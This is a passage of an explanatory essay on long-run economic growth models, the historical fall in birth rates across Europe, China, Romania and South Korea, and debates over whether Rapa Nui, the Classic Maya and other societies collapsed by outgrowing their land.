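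Roodman also tested whether the model could have predicted the Industrial Revolution. He fitted it to the data up to 1700 and found that actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulated futures. In similar tests for 1870 and 1913, actual output was again above the 90th percentile. The nineteenth century therefore looks like a break from the earlier trend. Growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicts.

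In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson divides history into three phases separated by such breaks, each with its own steady growth rate. Output doubled about every 224,000 years among hunters and every 909 years among farmers, and would eventually double every 6.3 years under industry. His curve had an average error of 1.7%. The best hyperbola, the kind of curve von Foerster used, had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. But Hanson's curve was bound to fit more closely because it has eight adjustable numbers, while a hyperbola has only two or three.

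Hanson suggested that a fourth phase might begin within a century, with output doubling every week or two. Growth has not yet reached the speed he expected of the third phase. By Roodman's figures, the last doubling of world output before 2019 took 19 years.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) found very little support for a long, smooth acceleration in growth. He accepts that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution but thinks this may have been a single change. His main complaint is about the data. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book.

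That book is Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). Roodman quotes McEvedy and Jones as writing that they had not "just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often". Later researchers have relied heavily on the atlas. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), the economic historian Angus Maddison drew on it for all his estimates before 1500. Hanson took most of his data from the economist Brad DeLong, who had used Kremer's population figures. Different models can agree about the ancient world because they use the same guesses.

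Independent guesses at early world population differ widely. For 4000 BCE, McEvedy and Jones give 7 million people and the ecologist Edward Deevey gives 86.5 million. For the year 1, McEvedy and Jones give 170 million, and the midpoint of the demographer John Durand's range is 300 million. The choice between these last two figures affects whether growth appears to have sped up or slowed. If the population was 4 million in 10,000 BCE, McEvedy and Jones's 170 million implies that growth sped up from 0.037% a year before the year 1 to 0.061% between then and 1500. Durand's figures for the years 1 and 1500 imply that growth slowed from 0.043% to 0.035%.

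Kremer found that growth increased with population in Durand's and Deevey's data as well as in his main source. But growth since 1750 has been so much faster than before that almost any series ending in the twentieth century would give this result.

The researcher Paul Christiano replied to Garfinkel that removing the bad data weakens both theories. He thinks the better data, from 1500 onward, show continuous acceleration and don't fit three separate phases well. Garfinkel's alternative also needs to explain why many features of society changed together. The data can't settle what happened between the start of farming and 1500, because their errors are as large as the differences between the theories.

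A smooth growth curve would allow someone to estimate when the next acceleration will come, but if growth moves in steps, there have been only two since people began to farm, counting farming itself, which is too few to estimate when a third will come. Roodman thinks the infinite result shows where his model stops working. He expects some further acceleration if past patterns continue, most plausibly through artificial intelligence, but a crash is also possible. When he added natural resources that the economy uses up, the simulated boom ended in a plunge. That simulation assumes people do not change their behaviour as resources run down, and Roodman warns against taking it literally.

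### Room for institutions

In *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)*, a post on his blog ACOUP, Bret Devereaux accepts Malthus's logic but argues that the long run is too long to matter much. He is answering an objection he often hears from readers when he writes that ordinary people lived better under Rome than in Sparta. They reply that a better-run society would soon have more people who were just as poor. If population always absorbs the gains from technology in this way, it might seem not to matter how a society is governed.

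New farming methods, trade, mills, draft animals or lower taxes and rents can all create what Devereaux calls "headroom", output beyond what the population needs to survive. Premodern populations grew slowly, so they took a long time to use it up. In Kremer's equation, if technology improves by 20%, the population has to grow by 73% (1.2³ = 1.73) before income returns to its old level. At 0.1% a year, that takes about 550 years, longer than most states last. A plague, an invasion or another invention may well occur before then.

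Devereaux says that world population has risen more or less continuously since farming began, without ever stalling at a ceiling. McEvedy and Jones's figures are less smooth, with no growth between 200 and 400 or between 1600 and 1650, and a fall in the fourteenth century. But Kremer links the fourteenth-century fall and the seventeenth-century pause to wars and the Black Death. Devereaux doubts that the Black Death would have been much less deadly if Europe had had 10 or 15% fewer people, so these setbacks are weak evidence for Malthus.

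Even at the Malthusian limit, people with the same amount of food can live very differently. Devereaux compares two families whose members may each eat 3,000 calories a day. One lives in a plastered house with a tiled roof, good pottery and water from an aqueduct, while the other lives in a thatched mud hut and has to fetch water from a well. A society that needs fewer farmers can employ more people as potters and builders, or as soldiers and servants of the rich, and its institutions influence which of these it does.

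Institutions can also affect the size of the population. In Kremer's second equation, population depends on both technology and ȳ, the income at which population stops growing. He notes that ȳ may vary between countries with the incentives to have children. Suppose that customs such as late marriage make ȳ 10% higher in one country than in a neighbouring country with the same land and technology. If land's share of income is a third, the first country will have about 25% fewer people.

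Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, also gives institutions a role in invention. In his model, as in Kremer's, more people produce more ideas and more ideas support more people, but population growth alone does not produce the modern take-off. In his simulations, arguably the most important change was that inventors began to receive a larger share of what the economy produced. A simulation can show that this change was enough to cause the take-off, but not that it did.

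## Would birth rates have fallen anyway?

In Kremer's model, population growth stops accelerating because richer families have fewer children, but the model assumes this rather than explaining it. Two theories try to explain it, and both imply that birth rates will fall wherever a society modernises. Birth rates have begun to fall in almost every country, which supports the theories. But they also suggest that the decline should have begun in the most developed country of the day, and it began in France, which was not the most developed.

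### Fewer deaths, costlier children

The American demographer Frank Notestein set out the classic theory of the demographic transition in 1945. He argued that farming societies lost so many children that they could survive only with customs and religious teaching that favoured large families. Better food, sanitation and medicine then cut deaths quickly, because everyone wanted to live longer, but the customs changed more slowly. In time, people moved to cities, where children cost more and earned less, and where school kept children from working.

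Falling child mortality matters because parents care about how many of their children survive. A couple who want three children to grow up need six births on average if half of all children die young, but only 3.3 if one in ten does.

The economist Oded Galor puts more weight on education. In his account, as Blanc (2023) summarizes it in *The Cultural Origins of the Demographic Transition in France*, population and technology drove each other's growth for millennia, much as in Kremer's model. During the Industrial Revolution, technology began to change so fast that children needed at least a basic education to cope with it. Parents then chose to have fewer children and spend more on each.

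In the model that Galor built with David Weil, parents value the number of their children multiplied by what each can earn. If each child takes 5 units of time to raise, or 10 with schooling, a couple with 30 units can have six unschooled children or three schooled ones. If schooling raises a child's earnings from 1 to 1.2, six unschooled children are worth 6 and three schooled ones 3.6, so the couple have six. If technical change raises the earnings of a schooled child to 2.5, three schooled children are worth 7.5 and the couple have three. Schooling doubles the time each child takes, so the couple choose it only if it more than doubles the child's earnings.

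### The Princeton project

Researchers at Princeton University set out in 1963 to record how births had fallen in Europe, district by district. *The Decline of Fertility in Europe* (Watkins, 2017), first published in 1986, summarizes what they found. Most births took place within marriage, so they needed a measure of married women's fertility that allowed for age. They compared each district with the Hutterites, a religious community in North America that did not limit births:

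I_g = B ÷ Σ(M_j × G_j)

B is the number of births to married women in a year, M_j is the number of married women in age group j, and G_j is the Hutterite birth rate at that age. Suppose a district has 100 wives in their early twenties and 100 in their late thirties. Hutterite wives of those ages had about 0.55 and 0.41 children a year, so the maximum is 96 births. If the district has 62 births, its index is 0.65, roughly the European average before the decline. The researchers dated the start of the decline to the first 10% fall in the index, for example from 0.70 to 0.63.

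They found no level of income or industry at which births began to fall. Some poor farming regions started at the same time as industrial England, or earlier. Language often predicted the date better, as in these pairs of provinces from Spolaore and Wacziarg (2021), in *Fertility and Modernity*:

| Region | Traditional language | Literacy in 1880 | Decline began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liège, Belgium | French | 59% | 1875 |
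| Bruges, Belgium | Dutch | 61% | 1905 |
| Barcelona, Spain | Catalan | 43% | 1865 |
| Bilbao, Spain | Basque | 46% | 1925 |

The demographer Ron Lesthaeghe made a closer comparison along the Belgian language border, matching 70 French-speaking villages with Dutch-speaking neighbours in similar economic conditions. Births fell first in the French-speaking village in 62 of the 70 pairs, and on average 20 years earlier. Luck cannot explain that, but all 70 pairs lie on one border, so they are closer to one comparison between two cultures than to 70 separate tests.

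The project's method also made economic causes harder to see. Suppose a minority of couples, perhaps the better educated, halve their number of births while everyone else has as many as before. The index falls by 10% only when that minority reaches a fifth of all couples, so a district could look unchanged for decades after its teachers and clerks had started to limit their families. Later researchers using more detailed data have found that economic conditions mattered more than the project allowed. Spolaore and Wacziarg likewise find lower fertility in regions with more education, more city-dwellers and fewer infant deaths. So the classic theory helps to explain how many children people had, but is much worse at explaining when the numbers began to fall.

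### Why France went first

France was an unlikely place for birth rates to fall first. In 1750 its literacy rate was half that of England and Wales, and its income per person took another century to reach their 1750 level. About half of French children died before the age of five until the mid-nineteenth century. Neither fewer child deaths nor a rising demand for schooling can therefore have started the decline in births.

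The French census began too late to show when birth rates started to fall, so Blanc used family trees that amateur genealogists had posted on geni.com. He counted the brothers and sisters recorded in them, for a sample of 31,553 people, and dated the start of the decline to about 1760. Within forty years French women went from having about 4.5 children each to 3.5, while English women were having almost six. The trees probably miss many people who left no descendants to research them, but they closely match censuses and other records where those exist.

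Blanc's explanation is secularisation. In 1791 the revolutionary government required priests to swear loyalty to the state, and Blanc uses the share who refused in each district to measure how strong the Catholic Church still was there. The Church condemned withdrawal, the main method of contraception, which people had known about since biblical times. Attitudes had shifted a long way in Provence, where the share of wills using secular language rose from 13% in the 1690s to more than 80% on the eve of the Revolution.

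Départements (administrative districts) where the share of refusing priests was 10 percentage points higher reached low marital fertility about ten years later. People born where every priest refused had about one more child than those born where none did. Literacy and urbanisation made no clear difference to when a département reached low marital fertility.

Priests took the oath thirty years after births began to fall, so the share who refused could reflect an older difference between regions. Blanc has two good replies. Before 1760, families in districts where more priests later refused had no more children than families elsewhere. And among people born in the same district to parents who had moved there, those whose parents came from more religious places had more children, so local laws and landholding do not fully explain the difference.

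Economic theories still have a part in this account. The link between secularisation and the date of the decline was twice as strong in densely populated départements, which would make sense if couples there already wanted fewer children and the Church had been holding them back. The causes of secularisation are unsettled, but Blanc suspects a backlash against a Church that had a monopoly on faith and close ties to an absolute monarchy. If he is right, France's early fall in birth rates owed a good deal to the outcome of its sixteenth-century wars of religion, which no theory of modernisation would have identified as a cause.

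### How smaller families spread

Spolaore and Wacziarg offer a model in which the economic and cultural accounts both hold. A couple have

f = (b + σ) ÷ c

children, or the biological maximum if that is smaller. Here b stands for the benefits of children, c for their costs, and σ for the stigma of limiting births. Suppose b is 6, c is 2, and the maximum is seven children. Without any stigma the couple would have three. With a stigma of 10 the formula gives eight, so they have seven. If the cost then rises to 2.2, the formula gives 7.3 and nothing changes. But if the stigma falls to 2, they have four children, and now the same rise in cost brings the number down to 3.6. Economic pressure can therefore build up for decades without any visible effect, and then act quickly once attitudes change.

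To trace how attitudes spread, "Fertility and Modernity" measures how far the traditional language of each of 775 European regions was from French, counting branches on the family tree of languages from 0 for French to 10 for languages with no shared ancestry. Italian scores 6. Comparing regions within the same country and allowing for geography, the paper finds that each extra branch delayed the fall in birth rates by about 2.2 years. The delay was 3.9 years in the smaller set of regions for which it could also allow for literacy, urbanisation, population density and coal. At the lower figure, birth rates would start to fall about 13 years later in an Italian-speaking region than in a French-speaking one, and 22 years later in a region at the maximum distance.

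Linguistic distance from English, the language of the first industrial country, made little or no difference to the fall in births once distance from French was taken into account. Distance from coalfields didn't matter either. Births therefore did not fall simply because industry arrived, although the two changes are often described as one.

Language in this study is a proxy for religion, migration and trade, among other things, so it cannot show exactly what passed from one region to the next. People also did not need to learn a new technique. The reformer Francis Place traced the contraceptive sponge in London to France, according to *Endogenous fertility in pre transition England*, but an English erotic work had mentioned it in 1740. The same paper describes the evidence for direct cultural transmission from France to England as speculative.

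The effect of language was strongest around 1890, when birth rates had begun to fall in the regions culturally close to France but not in the distant ones. By 1941 it had vanished, because the decline had begun nearly everywhere. The last regions to begin the decline included Salamanca in Spain in 1941 and County Dublin in 1943. Cultural distance delayed the decline, but no European region in the study avoided it.

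### A trial in London

England's birth rate began to fall abruptly in 1877, in towns and countryside and in every region at once. *Culture and the Historical Fertility Transition* (Beach and Hanlon, 2021) links the fall to a court case. Neither a slow spread of ideas from France nor a gradual rise in the value of schooling explains so sharp a break.

Charles Bradlaugh and Annie Besant, two secularist campaigners, republished *The Fruits of Philosophy*, a book on contraception, and told the police where they would be selling it because they wanted a trial. The trial became famous. The Solicitor-General argued that limiting births was against the law of God and man. The jury found the pair guilty, though a higher court overturned the verdict on a technicality in 1878. Newspapers that had avoided the subject now discussed whether married couples had a right to choose the size of their families.

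Beach and Hanlon first looked for the same break among people of British origin elsewhere. In Canada, a county entirely of British origin had 12–13% fewer births after 1877, relative to a county entirely of French origin. British-origin women also had about 4% fewer births than other women in the same county. The French-language Canadian newspapers they searched had not reported the trial. The United States and South Africa showed similar but smaller differences. Neighbours shared an economy and laws, so the change must have spread through cultural ties to Britain.

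Beach and Hanlon then tested whether the trial itself was responsible. They compared 98 English and Welsh districts where a new local newspaper opened in the three years up to the trial or the three years after it. The year of opening was largely a matter of chance, but only the earlier papers could cover the trial. Districts with an extra early paper had about 2.7 fewer births a year for every 1,000 women of childbearing age, a fall of roughly 2%. When they repeated the test around other years, new papers made no difference.

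This is careful evidence that the trial mattered, but it measures only the effect of one more local newspaper. People in every district heard of the case, so the size of its total effect is a matter of judgement. By the mid-1880s the gap between the two groups of districts was no longer statistically clear.

Beach and Hanlon accept that some other event might soon have had the same effect as the Bradlaugh–Besant trial. France's birth rate had already been falling for a century, and Germany's began to fall after 1900 without any such trial. Britain's would very probably have fallen without the trial too, but the decline might have started years or even decades later.

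### What governments changed

China introduced its one-child policy in 1979–80, after its total fertility rate had already dropped from about 5.8 in 1970 to about 2.7 by the end of that decade. If the rate is about 1 today, roughly two-thirds of the fall came before the policy, even in what seems to be the clearest case of a government forcing births down.

Government pressure contributed to the fall in China's birth rate in the 1970s, when a campaign known as "later, longer, fewer" pressed people to marry late, leave long gaps between births and stop having children early. Local officials enforced it, often harshly. Yet Thailand's fertility rate fell from about six children per woman in the mid-1960s to about two in the early 1990s with a voluntary family planning programme and no legal limit on births. Chinese births would probably have fallen a long way anyway, though perhaps less quickly.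 The government ended the one-child limit in 2016 and has allowed three children since 2021, but births have kept falling.

Romania tried the opposite in October 1966, when Nicolae Ceaușescu's government banned most abortions, which had outnumbered births by about four to one. The total fertility rate jumped from 1.9 to 3.7 in one year. Couples then found other ways to avoid having children, including illegal abortions that killed thousands of women. The rate fell to 2.9 by 1970 and was close to 2 by the early 1980s. It dropped again when a new government lifted the ban after the 1989 revolution.

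A government that banned the main method of birth control could thus raise births sharply for a few years, but could not restore the large families of the past, because couples no longer wanted them. In the model of stigma and cost, the ban made it harder to limit births but did not make having children more worthwhile.

### How low, and does it reverse?

The United Nations put the world's total fertility rate at about 2.2 births per woman in 2024, down from about 5 in the 1960s. More than half of all countries were below 2.1, the level at which a population replaces itself when few children die. Somalia, Chad and Niger still had rates near 6, but these had also fallen.

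China recorded 7.92 million births in 2025, 17% fewer than the year before, which implies a fertility rate of roughly 0.9 children per woman. In France the rate fell from 2.0 in 2014 to 1.6 in 2024, according to Bouchet-Valat and Toulemon's *People in France want fewer children*. Thélot, of the French statistics office Insee, reports that births there fell another 2.3% in 2025 and kept falling in early 2026.

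South Korea's fertility rate has started to rise from 0.72 in 2023, the lowest in the world. It reached 0.8 in 2025 (The Korea Times, *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025*, 2026) and 0.9 in the third quarter of 2026 (The Korea Times, *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record*, 2026). Births in the first nine months of 2026 were 14.3% higher than in the same period of 2025.

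Xinhua's *S. Korea's births rise for 27th month in September* (2026) gives the usual explanations: more marriages over the past two years, more people in their thirties, and friendlier attitudes to having children. Only the first and last could affect the fertility rate, because it already adjusts for the number of women at each age. Changes in marriages tend to come before changes in births, and marriages fell by 11.7% in September. Some of that fall may be because the Chuseok holiday was in September in 2026 but in October the year before. Deaths still outnumbered births by 4,705 that month.

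A very low birth rate can be partly an effect of timing. Suppose women born each year have their children at an age a tenth of a year older than those born the year before. Births that would have taken place over ten years are then spread over eleven, so the yearly rate falls by about 9% even though nobody has fewer children. When the age at which women have children stops rising, the rate recovers. Successive generations of French women born after the Second World War had fewer children by the age of 30, but Thélot reports that every generation born up to 1985 still ended up with an average of about two or more.

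Birth rates can partly recover when women stop postponing births. The Czech rate rose from 1.1 children per woman in 1999 to 1.8 in 2021, but fell back below 1.4 by 2024. No country whose rate fell below 1.3 has yet returned to 2.1 and stayed there. South Korea's rate has risen, but at 0.9, each generation is still less than half the size of the one before. In France, people now say in surveys that they want smaller families, and births to women over 35 have stopped rising, so women there do not seem to be just postponing births this time.

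### A general decline with local dates

Birth rates fell in very different countries, which suggests that the decline was general. They fell in Catholic Spain and Communist China, and in Bangladesh while it was still poor and mostly rural. In Iran, under a religious government, they fell from more than six births per woman in the early 1980s to about two by 2000. Unlike the first farming regions, these countries are not independent cases, since later ones could copy earlier ones and obtain modern contraceptives. But the copying still needs explaining, because people in very different societies took up smaller families once they had the example, and almost none have gone back.

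Birth rates would probably have fallen in most countries even if France had not secularized and Bradlaugh had never been tried. Fewer child deaths, longer schooling and city life gave couples similar reasons to want smaller families nearly everywhere. Local conditions determined how long those reasons took to have an effect. Birth rates in European regions began to decline in 1899 on average, with a standard deviation of 25 years, and the whole process lasted from about 1760 to 1945. The level to which birth rates fall also seems to depend on local conditions, and they may never stabilize.

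Someone who foresaw the decline in birth rates but not its date could still have been badly wrong about population. In 1750 France had about 25 million people and England 5.5 million. Blanc calculates that if France's population had since grown as fast as England's, there would be more than 250 million French people today, nearly four times the actual number. France might not have been able to feed that many people, and some might have emigrated, but an early change in private habits still affected its population more than any war or famine of the period. Forecasters face the same difficulty today because countries such as Niger and Chad are still near the start of the decline.

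## Did past societies collapse by outgrowing their land?

Where birth rates stay high, a growing population may use up its land before families become smaller. The best-known example is Rapa Nui (Easter Island) in the Pacific. In *Ecological Collapses of Pre-industrial Societies*, the geographer Jared Diamond (2000) listed it as a collapse alongside the Classic Maya, the Greenland Norse and the western Roman Empire. He defined collapse as a drastic local fall in population, in political, economic or social complexity, or in both.

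### Diamond's account of Rapa Nui

Rapa Nui covers 164 km² and lies about 2,000 km from the nearest inhabited island. Its people carved hundreds of stone statues, some weighing 80 tons, and dragged many of them for miles. When Dutch sailors landed in 1722, they found an almost treeless island. Eighteenth-century visitors estimated its population at 1,500 to 3,000.

Pollen in Easter Island's lake sediments shows that palm forest once covered the island. In Diamond's account, the islanders cleared the forest for gardens, firewood, canoes and rollers for the statues. The bare soil then eroded and harvests fell. Without big canoes, people could no longer hunt porpoises at sea, and porpoise bones vanish from the rubbish heaps around 1500. The population had reached about 10,000, and Diamond thought three-quarters of the islanders died through famine, war and cannibalism. In *Easter's End* (1995),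 he dated the start of the crash to about 1700. Because the island was isolated, he could rule out conquest by neighbours.

### A harvest that regrows slowly

The economists Brander and Taylor (1998), in *The Simple Economics of Easter Island*, turned this story into a model. It treats people as predators and the island's forest and soil as a single stock of prey, S. With L as the number of people and time measured in decades, the two equations are

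dS/dt = r × S × (1 − S ÷ K) − h × L × S

dL/dt = L × (φ × h × S − δ)

In the first equation, r is the rate at which a small stock regrows, K is the size of the untouched stock, and h is the share of the stock that each person harvests. (Brander and Taylor write h as the productivity of harvesting times the share of labour spent on it.) In the second, φ measures how strongly food raises population growth, and δ is the rate at which the population would shrink with no harvest.

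Brander and Taylor set K at 12,000 units, h at 0.000004, φ at 4 and δ at 0.1, and started with 40 settlers. At first the population grows by 4 × 0.000004 × 12,000 − 0.1 = 0.092, or about 9% a decade. The population stops growing when the stock falls to 6,250 units. But by then there are so many people that they harvest more than regrows, so the stock keeps falling and the population starts to fall too.

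How badly this turns out depends on r. Brander and Taylor ran the model with a regrowth rate of 4% a decade and again with 35%, changing nothing else:

| | Slow regrowth (r = 0.04) | Fast regrowth (r = 0.35) |
|---|---|---|
| Peak population | about 10,000 | 42,245 |
| Long-run population | 4,792 | 41,927 |

With slow regrowth, the population climbs to twice its long-run level and then crashes. With fast regrowth, it exceeds that level by less than 1%. In general, the population overshoots if

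r < 4 × δ × (1 − s) ÷ s²

where s is the share of the untouched stock that remains in the long run. Here s is 6,250 ÷ 12,000 = 0.52, so the threshold is about 0.71. But Brander and Taylor note that even at a rate of 0.15 or 0.2, the fall would be too small for archaeologists to notice.

The model is deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same history, but that history depends on which tree happened to grow on the island. Rapa Nui's palm was a relative of the Chilean wine palm, which takes 40 to 60 years to bear fruit. The common palms elsewhere in Polynesia take seven to ten years but cannot grow in Rapa Nui's cooler climate. Diamond found that Pacific islanders were more likely to lose their forests where rainfall was low or the climate was cool. Someone who knew how fast the trees regrew could in principle have forecast the fate of each island, but a general law that growing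 populations crash would have been wrong for most of the large islands.

Brander and Taylor chose their numbers partly to reproduce the history that archaeologists accepted at the time, so the good fit is weak evidence that the history was right. They assumed that settlers arrived around the year 400, but most recent estimates put the arrival between 1200 and 1280. If the model starts in 1250 with the same numbers, it gives about 2,600 people in 1722, close to what the Dutch found. But more than 90% of the forest and soil would have remained then, and the population would not have peaked until about 2150, so the model cannot explain why the trees disappeared so quickly.

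### Rats in the palm forest

The archaeologists Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo think rats explain much of the island's deforestation. Since at least *Revisiting Rapa Nui (Easter Island) "Ecocide"* (2009), they have argued against "ecocide", the idea that the islanders destroyed their own society by destroying their environment. The first settlers brought Polynesian rats, which ate palm nuts. In *Reassessing the Role of Polynesian Rats (Rattus exulans) in Rapa Nui* (2025), they calculate that the rats could have multiplied to 11.2 million within 47 years, and that eating 95% of the seeds would have stopped the forest from regenerating. In Brander and Taylor's model, this would have pushed r, the forest's growth rate, towards zero.

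Diamond blamed rats as well as felling, and Hunt and Lipo agree that people cleared forest. They disagree more about the effects of deforestation. Losing the palms may have reduced the islanders' food supply only slightly and opened land for crops. People also covered many gardens with broken rock, which kept the soil moist and released nutrients. If the islanders could feed themselves this way, they did not depend on the forest, and losing it would not have caused a crash.

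### Did the population fall?

Archaeologists have estimated the population before 1722 by counting radiocarbon dates, as Shennan and his colleagues did for early European farmers. Lima and colleagues (2020), in *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society*, used 244 dates to infer that the population fell in 1430–1550 and 1640–1700, and linked these falls to deforestation and a drier climate.

*Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* (DiNapoli, Crema and colleagues, 2021) attributes the apparent rise and fall in population around 1500 to the way radiocarbon ages are converted into calendar years. The conversion uses a curve, and where the curve is steep, as it is between about 1375 and 1500, the converted dates can bunch into false peaks. DiNapoli and colleagues simulated this distortion for four models of population growth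 and compared the results with 201 dates. All four models fitted, and all showed steady growth until 1722. But the sample was too small to show whether climate or forest loss had slowed that growth, so it would also be poor at detecting modest falls in population.

Hunt and Lipo also co-wrote that paper, but a separate team produced stronger evidence from DNA. Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024), in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders whose remains collectors had taken to Paris in 1877 and 1935. In a small population, people inherit long stretches of DNA from the same few ancestors, so neighbouring genetic variants tend to occur together. Each generation breaks some of these links, and the remaining pattern can be used to estimate the population's size at different times.

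The estimated population was smallest about 800 years before these people were born and then rose steadily. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues also simulated histories with and without a second fall in the 1600s. The histories that best matched the real genomes had no second fall, and those in which half the population or more died did not match. The results are therefore inconsistent with Diamond's proposed loss of three-quarters, but they don't exclude a loss of, say, a quarter.

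The same simulations matched best when the population grew by less than 0.3% a year. At 0.3%, 100 settlers in 1250 would have grown to only about 410 people by 1722. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues warn that their method measures relative changes in population, not head counts, so their results are better evidence against a crash than for any particular growth rate.

### How many people could the gardens feed?

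A large population in the past would have needed a great deal of food, so Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues (2024), in *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis*, used satellite images to measure the area of the rock gardens. They trained a computer model on gardens that archaeologists had found on the ground, using short-wave infrared images, which help to distinguish damp soil and different minerals. The best version classified about 82% of its test samples correctly. It identified 0.76 km² of gardens, whereas an earlier survey had estimated between 4.9 and 21.1 km².

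Davis and colleagues concluded that sweet potatoes from the gardens could have fed at most 3,901 people, compared with an earlier estimate of more than 16,000. But their calculation uses 760 hectares, and 0.76 km² is only 76. At their highest yield, 5.09 tons per hectare, with each ton a year providing 2,809 calories a day and each person eating 2,785, the gardens could have fed

76 × 5.09 × 2,809 ÷ 2,785 = 390 people

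Visitors in the eighteenth century saw several times that many, so most of the islanders' food must have come from somewhere else. Bones suggest that 35–45% of their diet came from the sea, and they also grew crops outside the rock gardens. The survey weakens the case for 16,000 people, because that figure assumed 31 km² of rock gardens, but it does not show that the population could never have exceeded 4,000.

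### A drought and a change of religion

The island did go through a severe drought. In *Prolonged drought on Rapa Nui during the decline of megalithic monument construction* (2025), Stein, Curtin and colleagues measured hydrogen isotopes in ancient leaf wax from two wetlands. On Rapa Nui, the heavier isotope is more common in rain when less rain falls. Its level rose from about 1550, enough to imply that the island got 600–800 mm less rain a year for more than a century. Today it gets about 1,100 mm a year on average. The size of the drop is uncertain because rainfall accounts for only about a quarter of the yearly variation in the isotope today, but other signs of drying, such as a gap in one lake's sediment, begin at about the same time.

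Statue platforms became rarer in the same period. Status had come from descent from the first settlers, but chiefs came to win power through a ritual athletic contest. Stein and colleagues think the drought may have contributed to these changes, but they accept that the population remained stable.

The island's documented population crash came later, in the 1860s, when Peruvian slave raiders took about a third of the islanders and smallpox killed most of those who remained. By 1877 about 110 people were left, down from roughly 3,000.

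### The Classic Maya

The Maya cities in what is now southern Mexico, Guatemala and neighbouring countries are a better case for a population crash. Brander and Taylor cite estimates of 200 people per square kilometre at the peak, and lake and soil cores that show deforestation and erosion. The southern cities emptied between the late eighth and the early tenth century, and scribes there carved their last known date in the traditional calendar in 909.

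Evidence for drought has grown since 1998. Nicholas Evans and colleagues, in *Quantification of drought during the collapse of the classic Maya civilization* (2018), used minerals from a lake in Yucatán to estimate that yearly rainfall had dropped by about half. Daniel James and colleagues, in *Classic Maya response to multiyear seasonal droughts* (2025), examined individual seasons in a stalagmite and found eight wet-season droughts of at least three years between 871 and 1021, the longest lasting 13 years. A farmer who stores a year or two of maize can survive one failed rainy season but not a drought that long.

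Politics also mattered, and in some places political trouble came before the eight droughts. The king of Dos Pilas, in Guatemala, lost a war in 761, and the remaining residents tore stone from their own palaces to build defensive walls. That was more than a century before the first of those droughts, though marine sediments suggest an earlier dry spell at about that time. Chichén Itzá, in the drier north, flourished while many wetter southern cities were emptying, so drought alone cannot explain the order in which cities fell. Drought probably made a breakdown much more likely across the region, while wars, trade routes and the standing of local kings influenced which cities fell first. Millions of Maya people live in the region today.

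### Do states wear out?

The Maya had survived earlier droughts and wars. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter offered a general explanation of why a society survives one shock and succumbs to a similar one later. He defined collapse as a rapid, significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity. He argued that societies solve problems by adding officials, armies and public works. They use the most efficient solutions first, so each addition takes more resources and achieves less, until the state has little left in reserve. Captured treasure paid for Rome's early conquests, but later emperors had to fund their garrisons from yearly taxes. They covered the shortfall by reducing the silver in the coins, which were almost pure under Augustus but less than 5% silver by the 260s.

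Tainter's account explains why some societies collapsed when they did. The Chaco people of the American Southwest stopped building their great houses during a drought that began in 1134, although they had come through equally bad droughts in the previous century. Tainter thought that population growth had already stretched them to the limit. But the returns to complexity are hard to measure before a collapse, and without that measurement any society that falls can seem to have passed its limit.

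In *Theories and Models*, Sabin Roman (2023) makes a related objection to explanations based on resources or class conflict. Roman argues that neither can explain why a collapse came when it did, because scarcity usually leads a society to organise itself better and tension between rich and poor is always present. The objection applies to Luke Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* (2025), which draws on hundreds of societies to argue that states built on domination become fragile as their elites take a growing share. Kemp can reply that rising inequality matters rather than inequality itself, but few ancient societies left records good enough to track it. He also argues that collapse often helped ordinary people, who grew taller after the western Roman Empire fell.

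Kemp also worked with the ecologist Marten Scheffer and others to test whether states become fragile with age. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer and colleagues, 2023) uses data on hundreds of premodern states to estimate the risk of a state ending at each age. If the risk were always 0.5% a year, a state would have a 61% chance of surviving the next century however old it was. Instead, the risk rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. This pattern fits Tainter's and Kemp's explanations equally well. Part of the rise may reflect gaps in the records, since states that fell within a few years are the most likely to be missing.

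Philip Riris and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (2024). Using radiocarbon dates from 16 regions over 30,000 years, they found that populations with more frequent downturns were better at resisting and recovering from later ones. Farmers and herders had more downturns than other groups but also recovered better. Survivorship could produce some of this pattern, because only a population that recovers can have many downturns. Otherwise the two findings are compatible, because Scheffer's team studied governments and Riris's team studied populations, which can survive the fall of a government.

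### Which cases, and what counts as collapse?

The contributors to the book *Questioning Collapse* therefore prefer to speak of resilience. As Savage Minds' *Questioning Collapse* (2010), a review on an anthropology blog, reports, they point out that the descendants of supposedly vanished peoples are still alive. Diamond replied that it made no sense to "redefine as heart-warmingly resilient a society in which everyone ends up dead". Each side has cases that suit it:

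| Case | Population | Political order |
|---|---|---|
| Rapa Nui, 1550–1722 | Probably no fall of half or more | Changed, as statue-building declined |
| Southern Maya cities, about 760–910 | Fell steeply | Kingship ended |
| Southern Iraq, about 2000 BCE–1200 CE | Settled area eventually fell by about 95% | Many states rose and fell |
| Henderson Island, before Europeans arrived | Nobody left | Ended |

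Irrigation ruined much of the farmland in southern Iraq by making it salty. But the damage built up over three thousand years, far too slowly to count as a collapse within a few generations.

A list of famous ruins contains only failures, so it cannot show how often societies that strained their land went on to collapse. Diamond included survivors in his Pacific cases. He named five islands or island groups where people flourished for centuries or longer, seven where the environment and the population declined, and five that were empty when Europeans arrived. By that count, 12 of 17 suffered a collapse. Rapa Nui, the most famous of the seven that declined, now seems to have been misclassified. If the other six were too, the count would drop to five of 17. Diamond attributed two of those five, Henderson and Pitcairn, to the loss of trade with Mangareva, an island 300 miles away whose people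 had cut down their own forest.

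## What have forecasts of ecological collapse assumed, and how have they fared?

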